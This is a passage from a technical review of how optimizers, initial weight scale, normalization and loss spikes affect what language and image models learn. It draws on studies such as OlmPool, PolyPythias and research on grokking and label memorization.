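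Their theory attributes the difference to the order in which networks learn patterns. In a simple linear network with small initial weights, gradient descent learns a pattern of strength s in a time proportional to 1/s, while a simplified Muon takes a time proportional to √s. For patterns of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent needs 0.25 and 1 units of time, so it learns the strong pattern first and by itself. The simplified Muon, which learns both patterns at once, needs 2 and 1 units on its own time scale, so it finishes the weak one first. This theory also uses infinitely small steps, so the difference it predicts doesn't depend on instability.

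Stability still affects which optimizer engineers can use. Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train large models with SGD because of its many instabilities. Adam and Muon are therefore partly fixes for instability, and using them changes the order in which a network learns its features. As a result, large models may lack some of SGD's bias toward simple solutions, even if their training never had a loss spike.

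### Rare facts in language models

Muon's equal treatment of strong and weak patterns seems to help with rare facts. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 160 million weights on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared often and most rarely. The model answered questions about details such as their birthdays and employers. Whether trained with SGD, Adam or Muon, it answered nearly perfectly about the people who appeared often. On rare people, it did better with Adam than with SGD, and clearly better still with Muon.

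Wang and colleagues explain this by treating part of the network as a table of facts in which each fact has its own direction. Suppose 20% of the facts make up 80% of the training data, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. Gradient descent's first step then changes the network's memory of a common fact about 16 times as much as its memory of a rare one. Muon's first step changes both by nearly the same amount. Adam falls between the two, and how evenly it updates common and rare facts depends on how the network encodes them.

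Wang and colleagues used Muon for some parts of a language model and Adam for the rest to find where Muon helped. On ordinary web text, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for the parts that determine which earlier words the model attends to gave a loss of 3.89. Using it only for the parts thought to store facts gave 3.59, almost the full gain.

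These results don't show how long the difference lasts. Muon had reached a lower loss than Adam at the same number of steps, so part of its advantage on rare facts may be that it was further along in training. A comparison at equal loss would show whether Adam produces a different kind of model or just takes longer. Wang and colleagues' simulations suggest that the gap between common and rare facts shrinks once a model has learned all of them well.

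Other comparisons of Muon and Adam are less one-sided. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports that both learned core features better than SGD on data with spurious correlations. Adam did slightly better than Muon on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and about as well on CelebA.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found that language models forget less when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining. They attribute this to the way each optimizer shapes the model's activations and the loss around the pretrained weights. When they used the same optimizer for both stages, Muon did worse than AdamW at fine-tuning for reasoning tasks. In principle, someone could fine-tune a model with several optimizers and guess from the amount of forgetting which one its developers had used in pretraining, but this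 wouldn't show whether training had ever been unstable.

Curvature is one confounder in optimizer comparisons. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) reports higher sharpness under Adam than under Muon in a test with artificial text. As some items became much more common than others, the gap grew from 0.63 to 1.13 times Muon's average sharpness on balanced data. So two optimizers that treat rare items differently may also differ in sharpness, and either difference could affect the result.

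Batch size can also change which optimizer performs best. Dang and colleagues trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers, tuning each one separately at every batch size. SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, gave the lowest loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens but came third at 2 million, where Shampoo was best. An experiment at a single batch size could therefore show an advantage for one optimizer that disappears at another batch size.

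In the same study, Dang and colleagues took a partly trained language model and suddenly made its batches 16 times larger, which left its loss higher than that of a run that kept small batches. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 directions of sharpest curvature, out of about 85 million, removed 35% to 59.5% of this gap over the next 8% of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions removed at most 3%. Noise and curvature therefore act together in a tiny fraction of the model's directions. The experiment measured only loss, so it does not show whether those directions affect which features the model uses.

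### Composing rules or memorizing cases

The size of the initial weights can decide whether a Transformer learns a general rule or a set of separate cases. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, gave a model sequences that contained a number followed by two instructions. There were four instructions:

- 1 means add 5.
- 2 means add 1.
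- 3 means subtract 2.
- 4 means subtract 8.

The model had to apply both instructions to the number. For example, 50 followed by instructions 1 and 2 should give 56. Of the 16 possible pairs, 14 followed the rule in training. The researchers deliberately gave the pair (3, 4) a wrong answer, subtracting 6 instead of 10. They left the pair (4, 3) out of training.

The model's answer for the missing pair, (4, 3), shows what it has learned. A model that composes the two instructions turns 50 into 40, while one that treats (4, 3) as the same case as (3, 4) copies the exception and answers 44. The training data fit both answers, so the model's choice between them is a disposition in the strict sense.

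Zhang and colleagues drew the initial weights at random with a standard deviation of 1/d^γ, where d is the number of inputs to a layer. When d = 400, the standard deviation is 0.05 for γ = 0.5 and about 0.008 for γ = 0.8. Models with small initial weights composed the instructions, while models with larger ones copied the exception. Deep models with even larger weights did badly on new numbers, even for pairs they had seen. GPT-2 showed a similar switch from copying to composing.

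They argue that small initial weights have to grow before the model can do anything complicated. Learning four separate instructions takes less growth than learning every pair, so the model finds that solution first. With larger initial weights, it can learn ten separate cases, one for each pair regardless of order. With very large ones, it can memorize individual answers.

The initial scale is part of the parameterization, and Zhang and colleagues point out that most earlier work on it in language models aimed to keep training stable. Their experiment shows that the initial scale can also affect how a model handles an unfamiliar combination, but not that instability causes the difference. They also found that, within limits, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay favoured composing, so the best initial scale probably depends on the other settings.

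### Grokking as late feature learning

Initial scale also helps explain grokking, the delayed generalization that Thilak and colleagues linked to spikes. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that a network first fits its training data using the features it started with (the lazy regime), and only later changes those features and learns to generalize.

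They tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. If α is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the network can fit the data while its features barely change. Larger values of α lengthened the delay before generalization, and small enough values removed it. Lowering α also removed the delay in a one-layer Transformer learning modular addition.

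The amount of training data matters too. One of their tasks was to learn the square of a single hidden combination of D input numbers. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples for this, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that means roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. With a number in between, such as 1,000, a lazy network fits the training data but does badly on new examples until its features change. With far more data, the network would generalize from the start, without a delay.

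Kumar and colleagues observed grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Grokking therefore does not always require slingshots, which are a product of adaptive optimizers such as Adam. The total size of the weights grew during these runs, so shrinking weights cannot be the general explanation either. Kumar and colleagues suggest that earlier studies linked large initial weights to grokking because such weights are one way to make a network lazy.

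Later theory supports this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slower move towards the rich solution that weight decay starts or speeds up. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, attributes grokking to a poor initial weight scale that engineers can correct before training starts.

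The lazy-to-rich account and the numerical account from the previous section can both be right. The initial scale affects how long a network takes to develop useful features, and Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors can stop training before that happens. A spike might then restart progress by moving the weights out of the lazy regime, much like the catapults in wide networks. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the causal role of weight size in grokking remains unclear, even though jumps in generalization often come with instability and growing weights.

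A sweep could test this by varying α in two sets of runs, one with the ordinary loss and one with a numerically corrected loss that prevents the spikes. If spikes help by ending lazy training, preventing them should delay generalization when α is large and make little difference when α is small.

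## Matched training runs with and without normalization

Researchers test normalization with matched runs, training two networks on the same data with the same settings but including the normalization layer in only one. They use this design because a layer is either present or absent at a given point in a network, whereas a learning rate can be raised gradually. If both runs are stable and the networks still differ by more than a change of seed would explain, the difference comes from the normalization rather than from instability. The comparison fails when the run without normalization diverges, which is when engineers need normalization most.

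### Three kinds of normalization

Batch normalization, common in image networks, rescales one neuron at a time using all the examples in the batch. If z is the neuron's activation on one example, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations across the batch, the output is:

y = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the offset β are trainable, so the network can undo some of the rescaling.

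Layer normalization, the usual choice in Transformers, uses the same formula but computes μ and σ from the components of a single activation vector. The vector (2, 4, 6) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so it becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before the gain and offset. The vector (20, 40, 60) gives the same result because the formula discards overall size. RMSNorm does not subtract μ.

QK norm applies RMSNorm to the queries Q and the keys K in attention, where RMS is the root mean square of a vector's components:

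Q̂ = γ_Q · Q/RMS(Q)

K̂ = γ_K · K/RMS(K)

In a deep network, activations can grow or shrink from layer to layer until the gradients become useless. Batch normalization counters this by rescaling them between layers. Researchers still disagree about why it also speeds up training. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) reviews the debate. The original explanation was that batch normalization stops the inputs of each layer from drifting during training. Later work credited a smoother loss or lower sharpness instead, but an analysis of the Hessian found that batch normalization doesn't always make the loss smoother.

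Layer normalization controls the size of activations and gradients in Transformers without depending on the batch. QK norm limits attention scores by normalizing queries and keys. Suppose a query and a key each have 128 components and the gains are 1. After QK norm, both vectors have a length of √128, so their dot product is at most 128. Attention divides the dot product by √128, which limits the score to about 11.3. Without QK norm, scores have no upper limit, and doubling the length of every query and key quadruples every score.

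### Where the normalization sits

Let x be a Transformer's running total, F(x) the output that a sublayer adds to it, and N the normalization. The original design, Post-LN, normalizes the sum, giving N(x + F(x)). Most later models use Pre-LN, which normalizes the sublayer's input instead, giving x + F(N(x)). *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) explains the switch with a theoretical analysis. At the start of training, Post-LN produces large gradients near the output, so engineers have to warm up the learning rate slowly. Pre-LN keeps the gradients moderate, so engineers can leave out the warm-up.

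The position of normalization also affects which layers contribute most to performance. *Mix-LN* (2024) compares the two designs in language models with 130 million weights. With Pre-LN, the deeper layers became very similar to one another, and removing most of the layers after the first hardly changed performance. With Post-LN, the early layers could be removed with little effect, but the last three were critical. Gradients at the start of training followed the same pattern. They were very small in the early layers with Post-LN and smaller in the later layers with Pre-LN. A choice that engineers make for stability therefore determined where in the network learning took place, although this comparison doesn't show whether the two designs behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

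### Memorizing wrong labels

Wrong labels are a good test of memorization because a network can't infer them from general patterns in the data. Doan and colleagues randomly changed between 5% and 30% of the training labels in four image datasets. They then trained five kinds of network, each with and without batch normalization, for 200 passes through the data, and repeated each experiment five times. The networks with batch normalization consistently fitted more of the wrong labels. For a 50-layer network trained on handwritten digits, removing batch normalization lowered accuracy on the wrong labels by 3 to 29 percentage points, and the gap widened as the share of wrong labels grew. At a learning rate ten times higher, networks without batch normalization still memorized less in 18 of 20 combinations of network and dataset.

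Because batch normalization speeds up training, the other versions might have memorized less only because they were further behind. To check this, Doan and colleagues compared saved copies of the networks matched by number of training steps, test loss, or accuracy. The versions with batch normalization had still memorized more, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference.

The effect also occurs without batch statistics. In 18- and 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10, layer normalization increased memorization, as did group and instance normalization, which rescale parts of a single image's activations. The increase appeared at every share of wrong labels tested.

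The largest differences came from a vision Transformer with and without layer normalization. The table gives its accuracy on the corrupted labels.

| Share of wrong labels | Layer normalization | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1% | No | 5.5% | 5.5% | 25.9% | 49.4% |
| 5% | Yes | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
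| 5% | No | 13.5% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 46.6% |

These numbers are hard to interpret because a network that has learned the true digits and ignores the wrong labels would score near zero, but so might one that has learned very little. Accuracy on correctly labelled images would separate the two cases, but Doan and colleagues don't give it for this network. They do give it for the convolutional networks, where removing batch normalization lowered test accuracy somewhat, but much less than it reduced memorization.

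Memorization also makes it easier to find out whether a particular image was in the training data. Doan and colleagues ran a standard attack that tests for this on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels. It worked about 5% better against networks with batch normalization than against those without. With clean labels the difference was at least 1%, and it remained when they compared networks with equal accuracy on clean data.

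### The role of the gain

Doan and colleagues trace the effect to the gain γ. Batch normalization multiplies differences in a neuron's activation by γ/σ, and it multiplies the gradients that flow back through the neuron by the same ratio. Consider a mislabelled example whose activation lies t standard deviations from the mean of a batch of B examples. Assume that the network already fits the rest of the batch and that the example has little in common with it. In one step, the network's margin in favour of the wrong label then grows faster than it would without batch normalization, by a factor of about:

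(γ/σ)² · (1 − (1 + t²)/B)²

The second part accounts for the example's own influence on the batch mean and standard deviation. If γ = 1, σ = 0.5, t = 5 and B = 256, the first part is 4 and the second is 0.81, so the margin grows about 3.2 times as fast.

The ratio γ/σ also tends to rise during training. Unusual examples that the network hasn't fitted yet push γ up, whereas σ depends mostly on typical ones. A larger γ then makes the unusual examples easier to fit. Liang and colleagues considered a different explanation, in which batch normalization spreads representations out and so makes single examples easier to isolate, and both explanations could be true.

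To test their account, Doan and colleagues kept batch normalization but added a penalty on γ/σ to the loss. Memorization of the wrong labels fell from 100% to almost nothing, while accuracy on the correctly labelled images stayed close to 100%. So normalization need not cause memorization if something limits the gains. But the penalty may work partly by leading the network to enlarge the weights that feed into a neuron, which raises σ without changing the output. Larger weights act like a lower learning rate, as in Barron and colleagues' account of spikes.

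### A task where batch normalization suppresses memorization

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) found the opposite effect in *To Grok or Not to Grok*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to add numbers modulo 97 and replaced some of the training labels with random ones. Researchers can tell which neurons carry out the addition in this task because their weights rise and fall periodically as the input number increases, while the weights of memorizing neurons have no such pattern. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels, but its accuracy on new examples stayed high.

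With full-batch training and no normalization or other regularization, the network learned the rule and also memorized the mislabeled examples. With batch normalization after the hidden layer and 20% of the labels wrong, it was right on nearly all new examples but matched only about 80% of the training labels, because it gave the true sum where the label was wrong. The network still had about as many memorizing neurons as before, but batch normalization had given them small gains and the periodic neurons large ones, so the memorizing neurons had little influence on the output.

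Gains were decisive in both studies, but they amplified memorization in one and suppressed it in the other. Depth is the best-supported explanation for the difference, because Doshi and colleagues varied it directly. When they added a layer, batch normalization no longer stopped the memorization. It still gave larger gains to periodic neurons near the output, but it didn't sort neurons near the input this way. Doan and colleagues used even deeper networks.

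The task probably matters too. Modular addition has an exact rule that a separate group of neurons can carry out, so the network can suppress the other neurons without losing anything. In a network that classifies photographs, the same neuron may help with both typical and unusual images. The loss function also differed. Doshi and colleagues mainly used squared error, and when they switched to cross-entropy, the network needed much stronger regularization before it ignored wrong labels.

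Some of the benefit may come from batch noise rather than normalization itself, since training with smaller batches made the network ignore more of the wrong labels even without normalization. Layer normalization also helped somewhat, but its gains did not separate the two kinds of neuron.

### Transformers without layer normalization

Whether layer normalization encourages memorization in Transformers depends on what researchers remove and what they replace it with. Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, removed its trainable parameters. This made memorization worse in Pre-LN models, because layer normalization mainly keeps learning stable there. In Post-LN models, it mainly affected memorization. The layers near the input mattered most, a result they checked on 13 models and six image and text datasets. Vision Transformers are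 normally Pre-LN, so the Pre-LN result seems to contradict Doan and colleagues' table, but Doan and colleagues removed the whole operation rather than only its parameters.

Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, replaced layer normalization in GPT-2-style language models with a function that bounds each activation:

y = γ · tanh(αx) + β

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α is a trainable weight that sets how quickly the output approaches those limits. The table shows the loss on held-out text for models with 64 million weights, averaged over three seeds.

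| Training tokens | Layer normalization | Tanh | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.38 | 6.82 | −27% |
| 10 million | 4.26 | 4.51 | +6% |
| 50 million | 3.67 | 4.39 | +20% |
| 118 million | 3.63 | 4.31 | +19% |

When trained on one million tokens, the normalized model memorized its training text. Its training loss fell to 0.12, but its loss on new text was not far below 10.8, the loss from guessing evenly among all 50,257 possible tokens. The tanh model's training loss stopped at 2.47, and it did better on new text. With more training data, preventing memorization helped less, and the tanh model did worse than the normalized model.

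Tanh's bound on activations explains much of this. About half of the activations were close to tanh's limits in the smallest data setting, compared with 23% in the largest, and a crude version that cut activations off at −1 and 1 gave the same pattern. Verma also trained a normalized model on the largest dataset with dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. At a dropout rate of 50%, its loss was 4.30, practically the same as the tanh model's 4.31. The experiment therefore compares layer normalization with a strong regularizer, rather than only removing normalization.

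The runs were also short, and doubling them from 5,000 to 10,000 steps shrank the tanh model's disadvantage on the largest dataset from 19% to 11%, so part of it was slower learning. The results also changed in larger models. With one million tokens, tanh made almost no difference at 1.3 billion weights or above, but with ten million tokens it lowered the loss of a model with 354 million weights by 24%. In a newer architecture modelled on Llama, Meta's family of language models, two of six tanh runs barely improved on their starting loss, so that architecture still needed normalization to train reliably.

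Normalized networks appear to fit more of their training data, based on results from Verma and from Doan and colleagues. Whether this helps depends on how much of the data is worth fitting. Singhal and Kim's Pre-LN models are the main exception.

### Taking normalization out after training

A network may need normalization to train but hardly use it afterward. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing layer normalization from trained GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. They replaced σ in the formula with a constant, its average over many tokens, so the layer no longer adapts to the size of each vector and becomes a linear operation.

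Replacing all the layers at once ruined the models beyond repair, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned the model for a few steps after each replacement, for 300 to 800 steps in total. The loss usually jumped each time a layer was replaced, and some attempts failed with exploding gradients. To stabilize training, the researchers added a penalty that kept the size of the activations similar from token to token.

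The finished models worked almost as well as the originals. The largest, GPT-2 XL, had a loss about 0.03 higher on two collections of ordinary text than the best version with layer normalization, so the typical probability of the correct next token was about 2.5% lower. For the smaller models, the gap was up to 0.1 on one of the collections. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so layer normalization seems to make a small contribution of its own.

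This suggests that a fix can matter more for the path of training than for the function the model ends up with. But these models got their weights from ordinary training with layer normalization, so the experiment shows only that the final function can work without it. Training without normalization might not have found the same function, because a network could depend on normalization throughout training to reach a solution that no longer needs it.

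Removing layer normalization had a much larger effect on unusual inputs. GPT-2 XL without it had an average loss of 130 on an unfiltered collection of text, compared with 2.4 for the original. A handful of sequences caused the high average, and the median loss was only slightly higher than the original's. The failures disappeared when Baroni and colleagues left out texts with tokens that didn't occur in the fine-tuning data, such as control characters. A copy fine-tuned in the same way with its layer normalization intact had no such problem.

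The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Part of the reason is that a small set of neurons in the original model regulates confidence by changing the size of the final activation vector, which layer normalization converts into higher or lower confidence. These neurons have no effect once σ is constant. So a normalization layer can be part of how a model handles uncertainty and unfamiliar text, even where removing it barely changes the average loss.

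### OlmPool: the same data, different long-context skill

The largest set of matched runs comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open Olmo language models. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion weights each, which they call OlmPool. Every model saw the same 140 billion tokens in the same order with the same learning rates. Each then had 10 billion tokens of further training on long documents, to extend the amount of text it could handle at once. The models differed mainly in four design choices:

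- Normalization: whether they used QK norm, and where they placed the other normalization layers.
- Grouped-query attention: whether several attention heads (the parts of a layer that each make their own comparison between words) shared keys and values to save memory.
- Sliding windows: whether three out of every four layers could see only the nearest 4,096 tokens.
- Pretraining length: whether the model read 4,096 or 8,192 tokens at a time before the extension.

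The researchers tested the models with HELMET, a set of tasks such as answering questions about long texts. Scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 with inputs of 32,000 tokens. The models' designs are all close to those of leading open models.

Normalization had the largest effect of any single choice. Olmo 3 uses QK norm together with post-sublayer norm, which normalizes a sublayer's output before adding it to the running total, giving x + N(F(x)). Llama 3 uses Pre-LN without QK norm. The table shows the results of changing only the normalization in each design.

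| Normalization | Olmo 3 design | Llama 3 design |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN, no QK norm | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| Pre-LN, QK norm | 46.3 | 51.4 |
| Post-sublayer norm, QK norm | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| Post-sublayer norm, no QK norm | Diverged | Diverged |

Switching the Olmo design to Llama's normalization raised its score by about 6 points, and the reverse change lowered the Llama design's score by nearly 4. Under Pre-LN, adding QK norm alone lowered the Olmo design's score by 7.4 points but the Llama design's by only 1.0. The position of the normalization layers had no consistent effect.

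Random variation could account for some of these differences. OlmPool contains four pairs of models that differ only in their starting weights, and their scores differ by 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points. The 7.4-point loss on the Olmo design exceeds all of these, but neither of the Llama design's losses exceeds 4.5 points. Computing some layers in 8-bit precision, with the same starting weights, also raised one model's score by 3.9 points and lowered another's by 0.8, which Bertsch and colleagues regard as noise. The wider pattern supports an effect of QK norm, since the four best models don't have it and the nine worst do. However, those nine also combine it with other choices that limit attention.

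Scores fell most when a design combined limiting choices. Sliding windows lowered scores by about 1 point in a model without grouped-query attention but by 9 points on average in models with it. The number of limiting choices in a design, from none to four, explained 67% of the variance in scores, more than a formula that weighted each choice separately.

The measures developers usually watch during pretraining would not have revealed the problem. Pretraining loss accounted for 29% of the variation in later scores, and the average of 16 ordinary benchmarks for 17%. Even a short-input version of HELMET, run before the extension, accounted for only 32%. As in the shape-and-colour example, but on a realistic scale, models that were nearly indistinguishable on familiar inputs behaved very differently when the inputs changed.

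More training didn't remove the differences. When Bertsch and colleagues extended three of the designs with 50 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, all three improved, but the worst still scored lower than the Llama design had after 1 billion. In a separate comparison of two designs, the gap was about the same whether extension followed 140 billion or 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The three designs tested with a different extension method also ranked in the same order.

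### What QK norm does to attention

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so an attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads put it on the first few tokens of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Developers often try to remove sinks, partly because sinks make it harder to store a model in low precision. In OlmPool, though, models with stronger sinks did better on long texts (R² = 0.38), and models with QK norm had weaker sinks. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a sink harmlessly absorbs a head's surplus attention.

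They also hid a short piece of information in long documents and measured how much attention each model gave it while reading. Models with QK norm always gave it less. A possible explanation is that QK norm prevents attention from being selective enough. For one token to receive half of the attention among n tokens that otherwise have equal scores, its score must be higher by ln(n − 1), which is 9.0 for 8,192 tokens and 11.1 for 65,536. In the example with 128 components, QK norm limits scores to 11.3 unless the gains grow, which is barely enough for 65,536 tokens.

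The other measurements don't fit this explanation well. If QK norm made attention less selective, it should spread the weight over more tokens. Yang and colleagues reported this in 2025, in the study that first linked QK norm to poor long-context performance. In OlmPool, however, attention was less spread out in models with QK norm, and greater spread was associated with better scores. The models with QK norm therefore seem to concentrate their attention, but on less useful words. The amount of attention on the hidden information was at most weakly related to the scores. When the models wrote out that information, the heads that looked it up behaved much the same with and without QK norm. There is good evidence that QK norm changes attention, but it doesn't yet explain the loss of skill.

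Other kinds of normalization also affect attention sinks. When Baroni and colleagues removed layer normalization from GPT-2, the share of heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. The first token's activation vector had been almost ten times as long as those of other tokens, and this difference disappeared. Normalization can thus strengthen or weaken attention sinks, depending on where it is applied.

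### Stability as a confounder

Bertsch and colleagues also counted how often each run's gradient spiked, meaning it was more than six standard deviations from its mean. Runs with more spikes tended to produce models that were better at long texts (R² = 0.22). This is probably because QK norm both prevents spikes and harms long-context performance, not because instability improved the models. The same confounding can affect any comparison of models with smooth and rough training histories if the smooth ones also had more fixes.

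OlmPool provides little evidence about severe instability. All the runs used an optimizer that skips updates when the gradient is abnormally large, so the most extreme gradients never changed the weights. The results also omit the combination of post-sublayer norm and no QK norm, which diverged every time before 140 billion tokens. This omission matters particularly for the Olmo design, because with post-sublayer norm, QK norm has no disadvantage relative to leaving it out, which produced no usable model. An engineer who wants to remove QK norm must also move the other normalization layers or find another way to control the attention scores.

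All 26 models also shared one set of learning rates, taken from Olmo 3. Bertsch and colleagues argue that these were reasonable for every design, since depth and size barely varied. But Wortsman and colleagues showed that QK norm allows much higher learning rates, and a model trained at those rates might end up with different strengths. The comparison therefore measures the effect of QK norm only at these shared rates.

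### Skills and dispositions

OlmPool shows that a fix can cause large differences that aren't visible in pretraining loss and that billions of tokens of further training don't remove. HELMET questions have right answers, so a low score reflects a missing skill rather than a disposition, and OlmPool doesn't show that normalization changes dispositions. Differences in disposition could also be invisible in pretraining loss, but Bertsch and colleagues didn't test for them.

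Their 26 models would suit such a test. A researcher could fine-tune them all on examples that two rules explain equally well, then see which rule each model follows on short inputs where the rules disagree. Short inputs would keep long-context skill from affecting the result, and the four pairs with different starting weights would show how much the answers vary by chance.

A missing skill can look like a disposition. Suppose a user tells a model at the start of a long conversation never to share a certain document, and 30,000 tokens later someone asks for it. A model that gives too little attention to the early instruction may share it. To the user this looks like disobedience, even if the same model reliably follows the instruction in a short conversation.

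## What pretraining runs with loss spikes look like afterwards

OlmPool provides little evidence about severe loss spikes, so researchers have to examine runs that spiked and then continued. Most of this evidence is observational, so whatever triggered a spike may also have caused the differences researchers find later.

### Two spiking runs out of fifty

The largest public set of comparable runs comes from *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues. It extends Pythia, a family of open language models used to study training, with nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Counting the original, each size has ten runs with different seeds. Every run had the same settings and took 143,000 steps through the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. The release includes 154 checkpoints per run, so anyone can compare a model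 before and after a spike.

The researchers compared the finished models on four benchmarks where every size did better than chance. These covered science questions, physical common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. Within each size, they flagged any run whose score on a benchmark was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Only two of the fifty runs were flagged, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes.

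Coincidence is unlikely, because if spikes had nothing to do with scores, the two spiking runs at this size would also be the two outliers only once in 45 times. But the two runs don't seem to have been harmed equally. A regression that closely reproduced the ten runs' average scores put seed 4 at −2.80 standard deviations and seed 3 at only −0.57, while the other eight were between 0.29 and 0.49. Most of the evidence for lasting harm therefore comes from seed 4.

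### Training maps

To see how the two runs went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and the spread of their singular values. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along its independent directions.

They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats a series of measurements as coming from a system that moves between a few hidden states, each with its own typical measurements. The model assigned every checkpoint to one of five states, numbered 0 to 4. The sequence of states is the run's training map.

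All the other runs passed through the states in order. Seeds 3 and 4 entered state 2 too early and jumped to state 4 without ever reaching state 3, while the largest singular values and the spread of the singular values rose. Then the spread fell sharply, the runs dropped back to an earlier state, and their benchmark scores fell at the same time.

The weights had left the usual path long before the scores fell. So the spikes may have been a symptom of problems the runs already had, and may not have caused the low scores.

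The maps work poorly as an early warning, because they predicted final scores reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. With complete maps, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in scores at 410 million weights, but the regression fitted five counts to only ten runs, and one run accounts for most of the variance. At 160 million weights, where no run stood out, the same method explained 3%. The method in this form also requires several runs of the same model, because it compares each statistic with those of the other seeds at the same checkpoint.

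Another limit is that the seed changed both the initial weights and the training sequences, so either of these or the spike itself could explain the low scores. The software shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so runs with different seeds train on different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order. The release also includes six runs that vary only the initial weights or only the data, but those models have 160 million parameters, and the spikes happened in models with 410 million.

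Like HELMET, the benchmarks measure skills rather than dispositions. The closest to tests of disposition were two gender-bias tests, one measuring whether a model favors stereotyped sentences and the other whether it favors male words. Scores on both varied a lot between seeds, which the researchers attribute more to poor tests than to real differences in bias. They report only medians and ranges over all ten seeds, so the results don't show whether the two spiking runs were unusual.

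### How much ordinary runs differ

A trace has to stand out from the differences between runs that never spiked, and these are large. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two seeds give the same answer with Cohen's κ:

κ = (p − q)/(1 − q)

Here p is the share of questions on which the two models agree and q is the share on which they would agree by chance. On science questions, κ was about 0.5 from around step 10,000 to the end of training. With four equally likely options, q is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of questions. Two ordinary runs with nearly the same accuracy can therefore answer more than a third of the questions differently.

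The models' internal representations were more alike. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from each model's activations, and these worked about equally well across all seeds of a given model size. Two models with similar results on such a test may still give different answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models gave to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and r is:

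Σ p · ln(p/r)

It is zero if the two models give every possible word the same probability. If one model gives two possible words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, it is 0.23.

Using five seeds at each PolyPythias size, they found that models don't simply become more alike as they train:

1. Until about step 16, all models give nearly equal probability to every token.
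2. Until about step 256, they quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. Until about step 2,000, they grow apart as each starts to use context in its own way.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest ones hardly do.

In the third phase, every model got better at predicting text while becoming less like the others. By the end of training, the smallest models differed from one another about as much as they had at the start.

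Agreement between the models also depended on the type of word. They came to agree on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They disagreed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start. Dispositions concern unfamiliar situations, which probably resemble rare tokens more than common ones. If so, the variation between seeds is largest where a trace of a spike would matter most. The five seeds include seed 3, one of the two that spiked, so the figures for the largest size may slightly overstate how much ordinary runs differ.

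Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, found that benchmark scores often go up and down within a single training run, both overall and on individual questions. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints made the scores steadier. *K2-Horizon* reports an extreme case in which the family's 3.7-billion-weight model lost about 28 percentage points on a general knowledge test and 15 on a school mathematics test partway through a later training stage. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation, and the loss hadn't spiked. A difference between one checkpoint before a spike and one after it is therefore not enough to show that the spike changed anything.

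### What developers find when a run spikes

Developers' reports rarely examine the model's behaviour, but they help explain what happens during a spike. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) describes in detail the frequent loss spikes in the institute's previous model, OLMo-0424. These often followed a spike in the gradient, and the batches involved contained many long sequences that repeated the same few tokens.

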